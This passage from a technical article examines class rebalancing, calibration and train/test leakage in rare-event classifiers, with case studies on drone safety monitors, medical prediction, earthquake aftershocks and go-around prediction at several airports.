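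*Evaluating resampling methods on a real-life highly imbalanced online credit card payments dataset* (2022) reported the opposite result. With CatBoost, duplicating positives increased recall almost sixfold and nearly doubled F1, but it cut precision by 75% and PR-AUC by 27%. SMOTE cut precision by 92% and PR-AUC by 64%. The changes in recall and precision could be due only to higher scores, which have the same effect as a lower threshold. But PR-AUC depends only on how the model ranks payments, so its fall means that the ranking got worse.

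#### How much calibration suffers

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that SMOTE does little damage to calibration in random forests and gradient boosting. On five public datasets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives per positive, SMOTE raised the expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by only 0.009, and the improvement in ranking usually outweighed this. The damage to calibration had been much greater in logistic regression. Tree ensembles can probably confine high scores to the small regions where SMOTE puts its synthetic positives, whereas in logistic regression the extra positives raise every score.

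Dropping negatives was much more harmful, raising the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the dataset with 70 negatives per positive. The paper's main explanation is the small size of the remaining training sets. However, the standard correction for a changed class ratio repaired this damage, which suggests that the ratio was a large part of the problem. The same correction did not work for SMOTE, because its synthetic positives differ from real ones. Fitting a new conversion from scores to probabilities worked for both, but lowered AUC by about 0.002.

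### U-Balance and safety monitors

One recent rebalancing method, U-Balance, did improve a model's ranking considerably. Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, for monitors that use a machine's sensor readings to warn of danger. They tested it on 1,498 simulated drone flights, divided into 77,254 short windows. A window counted as unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

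U-Balance changes the labels of existing data instead of copying examples or generating new ones. It first trains a small neural network to score how erratic the drone's movement is, using experts' labels for some of the flights. It then relabels as unsafe some of the most erratic windows that were labelled safe, and trains the monitor on the new labels. On the drone data, it relabelled about 1,450 windows, which more than doubled the number of unsafe examples.

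The table shows average results over 30 runs, all with the same type of neural network as the monitor.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.873 | 0.498 | 0.633 | 0.939 | 0.670 |
| U-Balance | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.972 | 0.776 |
| SMOTE | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.556 | 0.913 | 0.606 |
| Random undersampling | 0.438 | 0.592 | 0.499 | 0.917 | 0.617 |

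The researchers compared U-Balance with 14 other ways to handle imbalance, and none of the 14 gave a higher F1 or AUC than training on the unchanged data. One of them, class weighting, is meant to make errors on the rare class count for more, but the weights chosen for the drone data were almost equal, so it could have little effect. The 14 alternatives also did not include moving the threshold, which could have raised the recall of the monitor trained on unchanged data.

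The team kept the test set's original labels and did not rebalance it. The test set still had only 13 safe windows per unsafe one, compared with 76 in the training set, because the team split the data by time and a larger share of the later windows happened to be unsafe.

If unsafe windows were as rare in the test set as in the training set, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, U-Balance's precision would fall from 79% to 39% and its F1 to 0.53. The monitor trained on unchanged data would have a precision of 54% and an F1 of 0.52. U-Balance's lead in F1 would almost disappear, although it would still catch 81% of unsafe windows, compared with 50% for the other monitor. Neither set has the ratio found in ordinary flying, because the simulator placed obstacles to make the flights difficult.

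AUC does not depend on the class ratio or the threshold, so the gain in AUC means that U-Balance improved the ranking on this test set. It probably helped because its new labels in effect trained the monitor to recognise near misses. The safe windows it relabelled came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle on average, compared with 10.9 metres for the other safe windows. SMOTE does not add this information because it uses only the recorded positives.

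The team also tested U-Balance on a four-legged robot walking through a forest, where a window counted as unsafe if the robot was stuck. F1 rose from 0.450 to 0.522. Here several ordinary methods also beat the unchanged data, including random undersampling at 0.485. But the test set had only 22 unsafe windows, so a recall of 0.776 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92, even if the windows are independent.

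### When to rebalance and when to move the threshold

If a model gives numerical scores and rebalancing does not change how it ranks cases, moving the threshold has the same effect on recall and false alarms as rebalancing. It also takes less computation, because a developer can try hundreds of thresholds on one trained model but has to retrain the model for every new class ratio or SMOTE setting. When the relative harm of misses and false alarms changes, the developer can choose a new threshold without retraining.

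Rebalancing is more useful when nobody can change the threshold, for instance in an old system that returns only yes or no. In that case, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend simply duplicating the rare examples if the algorithm is strong, since SMOTE worked no better. They recommend SMOTE-like methods for weak algorithms when a stronger one is not an option. For extremely rare events the evidence is mixed, so developers should test both approaches on their own data, comparing any rebalanced model with an unchanged one whose threshold they have tuned just as carefully.

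A developer who rebalances the training data should expect to recalibrate the scores on data with the natural class ratio before treating them as probabilities. Dropping negatives also discards real examples of harmless cases, which a model needs in order to keep false alarms low.

Tuning a threshold also has a drawback, because it requires positives that the model did not train on. When there are few of these, the result can be unreliable, as Wade and colleagues' samples with two zombies show.

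## How the split between training and test data inflates results

Test results show how a classifier will perform on new cases only if the test cases are new to the model and resemble the cases it will be used on. Leakage inflates test results by giving the model information during training or tuning that would not be available in use. Leakage is more likely with rare events because developers rebalance the data and use the same few positives for several purposes.

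### Oversampling before the split

Suppose a dataset has 100 positives and 900 negatives. A developer balances the classes by copying each positive so that it appears in nine rows, then puts a random half of all rows in the test set. For any positive row in the test set, the chance that all eight of its copies are also in the test set is about 1 in 256. Otherwise, at least one copy is in the training set, and the model can classify the test row correctly by memorizing that copy.

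SMOTE causes a milder form of the same problem. Each synthetic positive lies between two real ones, so a real positive in the test set may have several near-copies in the training set.

Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, measured the effect on data whose labels were unrelated to the variables, so the correct AUC was 0.50. They generated 1,000 cases with ten random variables, labelled 10% of the cases positive, and trained decision trees on half of the data at a time.

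| Rebalancing method | AUC, rebalanced before split | AUC, rebalanced after split | F1, before split | F1, after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying positives | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| SMOTE, five synthetic cases per positive | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Dropping negatives at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

When they copied positives before splitting, the trees appeared to have a recall of 84%. With the split first, recall was 23%.

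Dropping negatives at random creates no copies, so AUC was correct whether Blagus and Lusa did it before or after splitting the data. They therefore describe this method as free of the bias. But in their own results, F1 tripled when they dropped negatives before splitting, because that order also balances the test set.

The effect was large on some real data too. For 286 breast-cancer patients, 107 of whom relapsed, using SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.91 for predicting relapse, compared with 0.54 when using it after the split. On the largest datasets, with thousands of cases, the order made little difference.

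Rebalancing the data before splitting it can also lead a developer to choose the wrong rebalancing method. On a hepatitis dataset with 32 deaths among 155 patients, Blagus and Lusa found that copying positives looked like the best method when they did it before the split but was the worst when they did it afterwards.

#### Predicting preterm birth

The same mistake spread through research on preterm birth. Many studies used one public database of electrical recordings from the uterus, with 38 preterm and 262 term pregnancies. In *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, recall on the original data was below 20%, and the lowest error rate for several classifiers was 12.67%. A classifier that always predicts a term birth would have the same error rate, 38 in 300. Results improved greatly after the researchers applied SMOTE, and later studies also used it. *Improved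 Prediction of Preterm Delivery Using Empirical Mode Decomposition Analysis* recommended the method for avoiding overfitting.

Vandewiele and colleagues (2020) reproduced eleven of these studies in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*. According to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), they could not replicate the nearly perfect reported scores and concluded that the most likely cause was oversampling before the split.

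The recordings may still be useful for prediction. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* reports an AUC of about 0.94 with the split done first, using 51 preterm and 275 term recordings. This is better than Vandewiele and colleagues achieved with the same order of steps. However, it was the best result from a search for the most useful inputs, and such a search can inflate results in another way, described below.

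Readers can sometimes find the error from the published scores alone, which is faster than reproducing eleven studies. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* presents a method for checking whether a paper's scores could have come from the data it describes, and uses this method to detect the error in the preterm studies.

A simple version of the check relies on accuracy being the average of recall and specificity, weighted by class size. With 38 preterm and 262 term births, a recall of 96% and a specificity of 90% give an accuracy of about 91%. If a paper instead reports 93%, halfway between recall and specificity, its test set had equal numbers of each class. The researchers must have rebalanced the data before testing, and if they did so by oversampling, leakage is likely.

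Some researchers still oversample before splitting the data, even when they know the risk. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging*, Eley, Hlaing and colleagues (2025) classified 398 lung-cancer patients into three stages, applying SMOTE either before or after the split. Accuracy was 90.3% with SMOTE applied before the split and 76.0% with it applied after. More than half of the rows in the dataset oversampled before the split were synthetic. The researchers warned about leakage but still gave the higher figure as their main result.

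The two test sets also had different mixes of stages, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. But always guessing the most common stage would be right for 70% of the original patients, and the model tested on real patients was only about six percentage points more accurate than that.

### Records from the same person

Leakage can also occur without copying, when several records come from one person or machine. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the groups well, so a model trained on some of these people would do poorly on the others.

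Suppose a developer has ten records from each of four people and splits the records at random. The model learns that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, because a healthy person in the training data walks at that speed. The same four people appear in the test data, so the model's accuracy is 100%, although it has learned to recognise them and has learned almost nothing about the disease.

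Saeb and colleagues tested the effect of the split on real smartphone data, with 10,299 records of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking or sitting. When they split the records at random, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they put all of each person's records in either the training or the test data, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30. These activities are not rare events, but the cause of the inflated results would be the same.

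They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. In 28 of them, the researchers had split by record. The median error rate in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in papers that split by person. The papers studied different problems, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Both groups received about the same number of citations.

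#### The objection to splitting by person

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) records two reviewers' debate with Saeb and colleagues about the paper they had reviewed. Max Little, one of the reviewers, argued that splitting by person can make results too pessimistic. If each person's data form a distinct cluster, leaving someone out removes part of the pattern that the model needs to learn.

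He also pointed out that splitting by person does not remove other misleading clues. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can use signs of age under either split. He suggested trying both splits and, if the results differ, finding out why.

Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool has to work on people outside its training data, so it should be tested on such people. With a split by record, they said, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a patient's nose. In their simulations, the error rate from a split by person was close to the true rate on ten new simulated people, while a split by record gave a rate that was far too low.

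Little's objection does apply to very small studies. With two people, splitting by person leaves only one for training, so the 27% error rate comes from a model that nobody would use. The remedy is to collect data from more people, since splitting by record would only hide the problem.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the split should depend on how the model will be used. A monitor for a known patient can legitimately learn from that patient's past, so its developers should train it on earlier records and test it on later ones. A random split would be wrong here too, because the model could learn from records made after the ones it has to predict.

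In data on rare events, the positives often come from only a few people or machines. One failing gearbox may produce hundreds of positive records, and a random split would put some of them in the training set and some in the test set. The model could then get a high recall by recognising that gearbox. Flight data, covered in the next section, may have the same problem if records from the same aircraft, airport or weather conditions appear in both sets.

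### Neighbouring times and places

Records can be related even if they come from different people or machines. Suppose a model predicts each day whether an earthquake will occur in the next 30 days. The periods for two consecutive days overlap by 29 days, so their labels are nearly always the same. If a developer splits the days at random, most test days have close neighbours in the training set, and the model can do well by memorising what happened around each date. In real use, it would have no records from later days.

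In April 2026, the journal *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on predicting earthquakes in Los Angeles over its split between training and test data. According to the *Retraction Note* (Yavas, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent assessment found that the high reported performance depended on a split that was unsuitable for predictions over time. With a chronological split, the results did not support the paper's conclusions. Yavas disagreed with the retraction, but the note does not give his reasons.

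#### The dispute over aftershocks

An earlier dispute about predicting earthquake aftershocks is harder to settle. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into cells five kilometres across, and counted a cell as positive if it had at least one aftershock within a year. The network's AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a standard measure of stress in the rock. At a threshold of 0.5, the network's precision was 6%.

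The training set contained about 75% of the earthquakes, chosen at random, and the test set contained the rest. No earthquake was in both sets, which avoids the most obvious leak. But the sets were not separated by region or date. For example, the training set contained a 1968 earthquake from Hyuga-nada, off Japan, and the test set contained a 1996 earthquake from the same area. If two earthquakes in different sets were close enough in both place and time, some of the same aftershocks could count for both.

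The data scientist Rajiv Shah accused the researchers of leakage, reporting in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (Shah, 2019) that the AUC was much higher on the test set than on the training set, which is unusual. *Nature* declined to correct the paper and told him that its aim was insight into the natural world rather than the details of algorithm design. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes a similar reply from DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade, who said that they were earthquake scientists and had achieved their goal.

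That reply does not answer the objection, because a misleading test could also lead to misleading conclusions about earthquakes. However, Shah's evidence is not strong either. Leakage usually raises test results towards training results, but does not explain why test results would be higher than training results. The test set may have contained easier earthquakes, since the network's AUC was 0.77 for one large earthquake and 0.96 for another.

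Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, objected that the neural network was needlessly complex but did not question the split. Using the same data and split, they got an AUC of 0.85 from a logistic regression with two parameters, compared with 13,451 in the neural network. A version that used only the distance from the fault and the average slip reached 0.86.

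Meade replied that the original paper had already shown simpler models could closely match the network. The paper does report an AUC of 0.847 for two simple stress measures, but its headline comparison was with the much weaker standard measure.

Mignan and Broccardo found that a model with two parameters did as well as the network. A model that small cannot memorise particular earthquakes, so it would gain very little from related records in the training set. Leakage therefore probably contributed little to the network's AUC.

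### Choosing a model or threshold on the test set

A developer who tries several models on the test set and reports the best result has used the test set as a validation set. The developer then has no unused cases left to check how much of the best model's advantage is due to luck.

Choosing the model with the best test score inflates its measured recall most when the test set has few positives. Suppose a developer compares models that make independent errors and all have a true recall of 80% at the same false-alarm rate. The table shows the average measured recall of whichever model does best.

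| Positives in the test set | Best of 10 models | Best of 50 models | Best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| 200 | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 81% | 82% | 83% |

With 20 positives, any one model has about a 1% chance of catching them all, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of 50 models will. Adding negatives does not change these probabilities. Real models tend to miss the same cases, so the inflation is usually smaller than in the table, but a developer cannot tell how much smaller without new positives.

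Choosing a threshold on the test set inflates recall even if there is only one model. Suppose a developer wants a recall of 95% and picks the highest threshold that catches 19 of the 20 test positives. The 20 scores divide the range of scores into 21 gaps, and a new positive is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of those gaps are below the threshold, so the expected recall on new cases is 19/21, or 90.5%. The expected miss rate is therefore 9.5%, nearly twice the reported 5%. With 200 test positives, the expected recall would be 94.5%.

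The usual remedy is a separate validation set, as Saeb and colleagues recommend. But developers can still tune on the test set by hand, for example by changing how the program cleans its data after a disappointing test result and then running the test again.

In their reply to Little, Saeb and colleagues called this hidden reuse the most important problem with splitting by person. They suggested setting the test set aside from the start, or repeating the study on new people under a plan registered in advance.

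### Test cases that are too easy

Even a perfect split cannot correct a dataset that leaves out difficult cases. Developers often collect positives from records in which the event was unmistakable, and negatives from routine operations. They may also discard cases that experts could not agree on. A test set drawn from such a dataset has the same omissions as the training set.

Suppose that 60% of the events a classifier encounters in use are clear-cut, and that it catches 95% of those and only half of the others. Its true recall is 77%. Among harmless cases, 90% are routine and set off an alarm 0.1% of the time, while the other 10% resemble events and set off an alarm 10% of the time. The true false-alarm rate is about 1.1%.

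A test with only clear-cut events and routine negatives would give a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At one event per 1,000 cases, the precision calculated from these figures would be 49%, while the true precision would be about 7%. Correcting for the event rate does not help, because the recall and false-alarm rate are both wrong.

The aftershock study is a small example of how the choice of negatives affects a score. Its original dataset included cells down to 50 kilometres, even where the fault was much shallower. In a second version, DeVries and colleagues left out cells more than five kilometres below the deepest part of the fault. This removed about 20% of the training cells but only 3% of the aftershocks.

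The network's AUC fell from 0.849 to 0.833. The AUC of one of the simple stress measures, which was not trained on either version of the dataset, fell from 0.847 to 0.838. The dataset still extended 100 kilometres to each side of the fault, which meant that much of the task was to distinguish nearby cells from distant ones. This may be why distance and slip alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

Leaving out borderline positives has a similar effect. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases. A clinic has to assess these patients too, and they are the ones a doctor is most likely to want help with.

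### How common these errors are

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, which together had found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. An updated list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, last revised in May 2024, covers 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews.

They use the term "leakage" broadly, to include test sets that do not represent the population of interest. Their eight types also include giving the model information that it should not have. In one study, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether patients were taking drugs for it.

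The totals do not show what share of all papers is affected, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. The share varied widely between reviews: one found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions. In 23 of 41 genomics papers, the researchers had used the test cases as well as the training cases to choose input variables. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a minimum, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

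Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code themselves in their study of civil-war prediction. Researchers had reported that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers. Four of them compared the two approaches and favoured the complex models, and all four contained errors.

One of the four teams filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two others reused its completed dataset. If the procedure uses outcomes to estimate a missing value, that value can reveal whether a war occurred. The fourth team gave its models variables that were proxies for the outcome.

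When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. Leakage had affected both kinds of model, but a flexible model can probably make more use of leaked information, which would explain why the complex models had appeared so much better. None of the errors was visible in the published papers.

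## Aviation studies of go-arounds, hard landings and diversions

Several research teams have tried to predict aborted landings, which are rare, from similar flight records. They used different class ratios, splits and thresholds, and their published precision ranges from 2% to 94%.

In a go-around, pilots abort a landing, climb away and usually try again. They may do this because another aircraft is still on the runway or because their approach is unstable (too fast, too high or poorly aligned). At most airports, this happens in about 2 to 4 of every 1,000 approaches. A go-around is a standard safety measure, but at a busy airport the climbing aircraft may come too close to one that has just taken off. A warning a minute or two in advance would let the tower controller keep the departing aircraft on the ground.

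### Six airports compared

*Predicting Airplane Go-Arounds Using Machine Learning and Open-Source Data* (Figuet, Monstein et al., 2020) studies one runway at Zurich. *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (Hernández, Beller et al., 2022) uses separate models for Munich and Frankfurt. *A Tree-based Machine Learning Model for Go-around Detection and Prediction* (Dhief, Alam et al.) uses ten months of arrivals at Philadelphia. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (Ding, Liu et al., 2024) uses three years of arrivals at New York's JFK. The main results in *Analysis of the Main Causes of Aborted Landings and Real-Time Prediction*, a master's thesis from Madrid (Zuazo Angulo, 2025), are from Barcelona.

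The table gives distances from the runway in nautical miles (NM, 1.85 km each). At a typical approach speed of 135 knots, an airliner covers the last 4 NM in a little under two minutes.

| Airport | Go-arounds | Positives in training | Positives in test | Split | Warning point | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 695 | 41% | 0.29% | Tested on all flights, including training flights | 5.4 NM | 50% | 2% | — |
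| Munich | 773 | about 5%, using SMOTE | 0.35% | Random | 4 NM | 21% | 91% | 0.88 |
| Frankfurt | 1,318 | about 5%, using SMOTE | 0.36% | Random | 4 NM | 43% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Philadelphia, reduced data | 206 | 6% | 6% | 80% training, 20% test | 2 NM | 56% | 90% | — |
| Philadelphia, all flights | 206 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 80% training, 20% test | 2 NM | 33% | 75% | — |
| New York (JFK) | 2,302 | 0.39% | 0.30% | Random | 4 NM | 92% | 54% | — |
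| Barcelona | 1,759 | 48% | 50% | Shuffled, three sets | 90 seconds before | 89% | 79% | — |

The AUCs for Munich and Frankfurt come from a comparison of algorithms that the researchers ran before the final tuning.

The results in the table cannot be used to rank the models because the tasks differ in difficulty. At Munich and Frankfurt, about 98% of go-arounds began in the last 2 NM, compared with 31% at Philadelphia and 44% in the New York test set. Part of that difference may come from the rules each team used to find the start of a go-around in the flight track. If a rule puts the start too late, the model's input includes data from an aircraft that is already breaking off its approach, which makes the go-around much easier to recognise.

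### Zurich

At Zurich, the go-around route from runway 14 crosses the departure route from runway 16. Two aircraft came too close there in 2003, and precautions taken since then have limited the airport's capacity. Figuet and colleagues hoped that good predictions of go-arounds could help recover some of that capacity.

The researchers used simple rules to search nearly 250,000 approaches between January 2017 and June 2020, and found 850 apparent go-arounds. They then looked at the tracks and removed training flights, equipment checks and noisy records. This left 715, so about one in six of the automatic labels was unusable.

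Their model makes one prediction for each aircraft, when it is 10 km from the runway. At that point, 695 of the go-arounds had not yet begun. The model uses the angle of descent, alignment with the runway, speed, height, the gap to the aircraft ahead, the weather and the type of aircraft. The researchers combined these 695 go-arounds with 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary landings and trained the model on half of this sample. They then tested the model on all 242,959 approaches.

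The best classifier, a random forest, caught half of the go-arounds with a false-alarm rate just under 7%, and 2% of its alarms were correct. The precision formula also gives 2%, since half of the 695 go-arounds is about 348 correct alarms and 7% of the 242,264 ordinary landings is about 17,000 false alarms. Over the three and a half years, controllers would have received about 13 false alarms a day and one correct alarm every three or four days.

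On the sample of 1,695 flights, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have produced 348 correct alarms and 70 false ones, a precision of 83%. Figuet and colleagues avoided this misleading figure by scoring the model on all the traffic, and they concluded that it was not good enough for real use.

Even the 50% recall may be too high, because the full set included the flights used for training. Only about 500 of the 242,264 ordinary landings were used for training, so they hardly affect the false-alarm rate. But about half of the go-arounds were used for training, and random forests often classify their own training cases very accurately. If the model detected 80% of those go-arounds, it must have detected only 20% of the others to reach 50% overall. Precision on new flights would then be below 1%. The paper does not report recall separately for the two groups, so the size of the effect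 is unknown.

A single rule would have been more precise than the random forest. If it had predicted a go-around whenever an aircraft was closing fast enough to catch the one ahead within 80 seconds, about 8% of its predictions would have been correct, but it would have detected only 16 go-arounds.

The researchers also tried to predict whether any go-around would happen in the next hour. This raised the event rate to 5% (819 of 15,791 hours) but discarded most of the information about individual aircraft. The median predicted probability was 5.6% for hours with a go-around and 4.5% for the rest, a difference too small to be useful.

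#### The pilot's decision as a label

Go-arounds are hard to predict partly because pilots often continue an unstable approach. Hernández and colleagues write that 2–5% of landings follow an unstable approach, and that only 5–10% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Ding and colleagues quote a lower go-around rate for unstable approaches, about 3%.

A program that identified unstable approaches perfectly would therefore have a precision of only 3–10% as a predictor of go-arounds. Many of its false alarms would be approaches that the pilots should have abandoned under their airline's own rules. The go-around label records the pilots' decision, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the approach was.

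Other go-arounds have causes that do not appear in the flight track. The Zurich model did worst on those that began close to the runway. Figuet and colleagues suggest that some of these followed a blocked runway or a controller's instruction, neither of which was in their data.

### Munich and Frankfurt

Hernández and colleagues worked on SafeOPS, an EU-funded project to develop go-around warnings for tower controllers. They collected 219,488 approaches to Munich and 370,855 to Frankfurt from April 2018 to February 2020. They applied SMOTE only to the training data and kept the natural event rate in the test data, so their precision figures need no correction for class balance.

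They first compared nine classifiers at 4 NM and chose LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Its Munich version, the earlier example of a high AUC with many misses, had an AUC of 0.88, a recall of 22% and a precision of 77%.

At Frankfurt, AUC would have been a poor guide to choosing a classifier at the thresholds the team used. Adaptive boosting had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a nearest-neighbour method, which compares each flight with the most similar past flights. But the nearest-neighbour method had higher recall (34% compared with 23%) and higher precision (89% compared with 62%).

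After tuning LightGBM, the team tested it at four distances on a random quarter of the data:

| Distance from runway | Munich recall | Munich precision | Frankfurt recall | Frankfurt precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 NM | 54% | 94% | 63% | 91% |
| 4 NM | 21% | 91% | 43% | 90% |
| 6 NM | 10% | 91% | 32% | 90% |
| 8 NM | 6% | 85% | 24% | 88% |

Precision stays high at every distance, but some of these percentages are based on very few alarms. The Munich figures at 4 NM come from 41 hits, four false alarms and 151 misses. At 8 NM there were only 11 hits and two false alarms, so a 95% interval for the precision runs from about 55% to 98%.

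Hernández and colleagues attribute their improvement on earlier studies to SMOTE, which, unlike dropping negatives, loses no information. Their results do not establish this, because they report no comparison with a model trained on unchanged data with a tuned threshold. Other experiments have found that this approach does as well as SMOTE with strong algorithms. The Zurich team also reported results at a threshold with a far higher false-alarm rate, which explains at least part of the gap in precision.

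#### Two meanings of a 7% false-positive rate

The Zurich and Munich papers both report about 7% false positives. Zurich's figure is the false-alarm rate, while Munich's is the share of alarms at 2 NM that were false.

The Munich model raised about seven false alarms in some 55,000 ordinary landings, or 0.013%, which is roughly 1/500 of the rate at Zurich.

#### The case for precision over recall

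The SafeOPS team held workshops with controllers and pilots to decide what the tool should do. They concluded that false alarms should be as rare as possible, even if the model then missed more go-arounds, because controllers would stop trusting a tool that was often wrong.

They also argued that a missed go-around does not create a safety risk, because controllers already handle go-arounds without any warning. This is reasonable as long as controllers do not start to relax when the tool raises no alarm. At Munich, the chance of a go-around is about 3.5 in 1,000 before the model makes its prediction at 4 NM, and it only falls to 2.8 in 1,000 if there is no alarm.

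#### The random split and the week of the year

The week of the year was the most important input to the Munich model at 4 nautical miles, but it was not among the top 20 at Frankfurt.

This may be a sign of leakage. Go-arounds come in clusters. Figuet and colleagues cite internal research by Airservices Australia, which found that a go-around is 18 times as likely within ten minutes of another. A random split can put flights from one stormy afternoon in both the training and test sets, and the model can then use the week to match the test flights to the training flights. That would help little in service, since the same week next year would have different weather.

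The data covered less than two years, so each calendar week occurred only once or twice. That makes it easier for the model to memorise particular weeks than to learn a seasonal pattern. The nearest-neighbour method also had the highest precision of the nine classifiers at Munich, as one would expect if many test flights closely resembled flights in the training set.

None of this proves that leakage occurred. Munich may have a real seasonal pattern, such as winter fog, and its flight data was poorer than Frankfurt's and may have varied in quality over time. Training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones would show how much the random split affects the results, but the paper doesn't report that test.

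A later version of the Munich model gives only indirect evidence about leakage. After the team reworked the data, leaving 646 go-arounds in 227,044 approaches, recall at 2 NM fell from 54% to 34%, a drop too large to be chance. Recall at 4 NM stayed at 21%. This pattern fits leakage no better than it fits a change in how the team labelled go-arounds.

### How controllers used the warnings

The value of a warning depends on what the controller can still do when it arrives. Beller, Özer and colleagues tested this with five controllers in the summer of 2022 (*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*). The controllers watched a simulated radar screen showing one aircraft approaching Munich and another waiting to take off from the same runway. In some runs the approaching aircraft went around 0.9 NM from the runway, and in others it landed. The researchers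 inserted correct and false warnings by hand, at 2, 4 or 6 NM.

Controllers normally keep aircraft at least 3 NM apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically. Without a warning, the two aircraft came within 1.93 NM of each other horizontally while less than 300 metres apart vertically.

A warning at 2 NM changed nothing, because controllers had already cleared the other aircraft for take-off. With a correct warning at 4 NM, controllers withheld the take-off clearance, and the aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically. Controllers then had to give only one instruction while both aircraft were in the air, instead of three.

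A false warning had a more serious effect at 4 NM than at 6 NM. At 4 NM, the departing aircraft was already on the runway, so once the controller had decided not to let it take off, the arriving aircraft could not land. The controller ordered a go-around, so the false warning caused the go-around it had predicted. At 6 NM, the controller could keep the departing aircraft off the runway. The airport then lost one departure slot, but the arriving aircraft landed normally.

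The model had its best recall at 2 NM, where a warning made no difference. At 4 NM, which the SafeOPS workshops had identified as the most relevant distance, it predicted only about one go-around in five.

The trials also show how much the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how controllers respond to an alarm. If they sent an aircraft around at every alarm from a model with Zurich's false-alarm rate, about 7% of arrivals would go around instead of 0.3%. The reworked Munich model would cause far fewer unnecessary go-arounds. In about 45,000 test approaches, it raised 27 correct alarms and four false ones at 4 NM.

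Using the tool would make it harder to evaluate. If a controller orders a go-around because of a false alarm, the flight record shows an alarm followed by a go-around, which looks like a correct prediction. To calculate precision from such records or retrain the model on them, researchers would have to separate out the go-arounds that controllers ordered because of the tool.

*From Prediction to Decision Support*, the project's summary on the European Commission's CORDIS website, concludes that the warnings improve safety and resilience, and that false predictions cause a negligible loss of capacity. The second claim is plausible, since there were only four false alarms in 45,000 approaches. But the benefit is also limited, because the tool gave only 27 correct warnings, many of which would have come when no other aircraft was in the way.

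Beller and colleagues do not settle how many correct warnings justify a false one. They note that they tested only one scenario, with fixed conditions, and did not study human factors. They also did not simulate missed go-arounds, because they assumed a miss would be the same as having no tool. The trials therefore could not show whether controllers become less alert when they expect a warning.

### Philadelphia

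The Philadelphia study shows the effect of the class ratio within a single paper. Dhief and colleagues had 132,118 arrivals, of which 662 ended in a go-around within 10 NM of the runway. For predictions at 2 NM, they could use only the 206 go-arounds that had not yet begun at that distance.

The researchers made a reduced dataset from the flights that arrived within ten minutes of a go-around and a random sample of the others. Go-arounds made up 6% of this set at 2 NM. A model trained and tested on it had a recall of 56% and a precision of 90%, compared with 33% and 75% for a model trained and tested on all flights.

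The first model's precision would have fallen much further in ordinary traffic. Its recall and precision imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, which would give a precision of about 18% at the natural go-around rate of 0.16%. This estimate is rough because the test set had only about 640 negatives, so a 0.4% rate represents just two or three false alarms. The reduced set may also have contained more difficult negatives than ordinary traffic, since many were flights that landed in the same conditions as a go-around.

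The model trained on all flights raised far fewer alarms, which kept its precision at 75% but is one reason its recall was lower. Each test set had about 41 go-arounds, so both recall figures are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

Dhief and colleagues reported both sets of results, but Hernández and colleagues quoted the higher figures, 56% and 90% for Philadelphia, when they compared their own models with earlier work. Their test data had the natural class ratio, so the fair comparison would have been with the figures for all flights, 33% and 75%. That comparison would have made the Munich and Frankfurt models look better.

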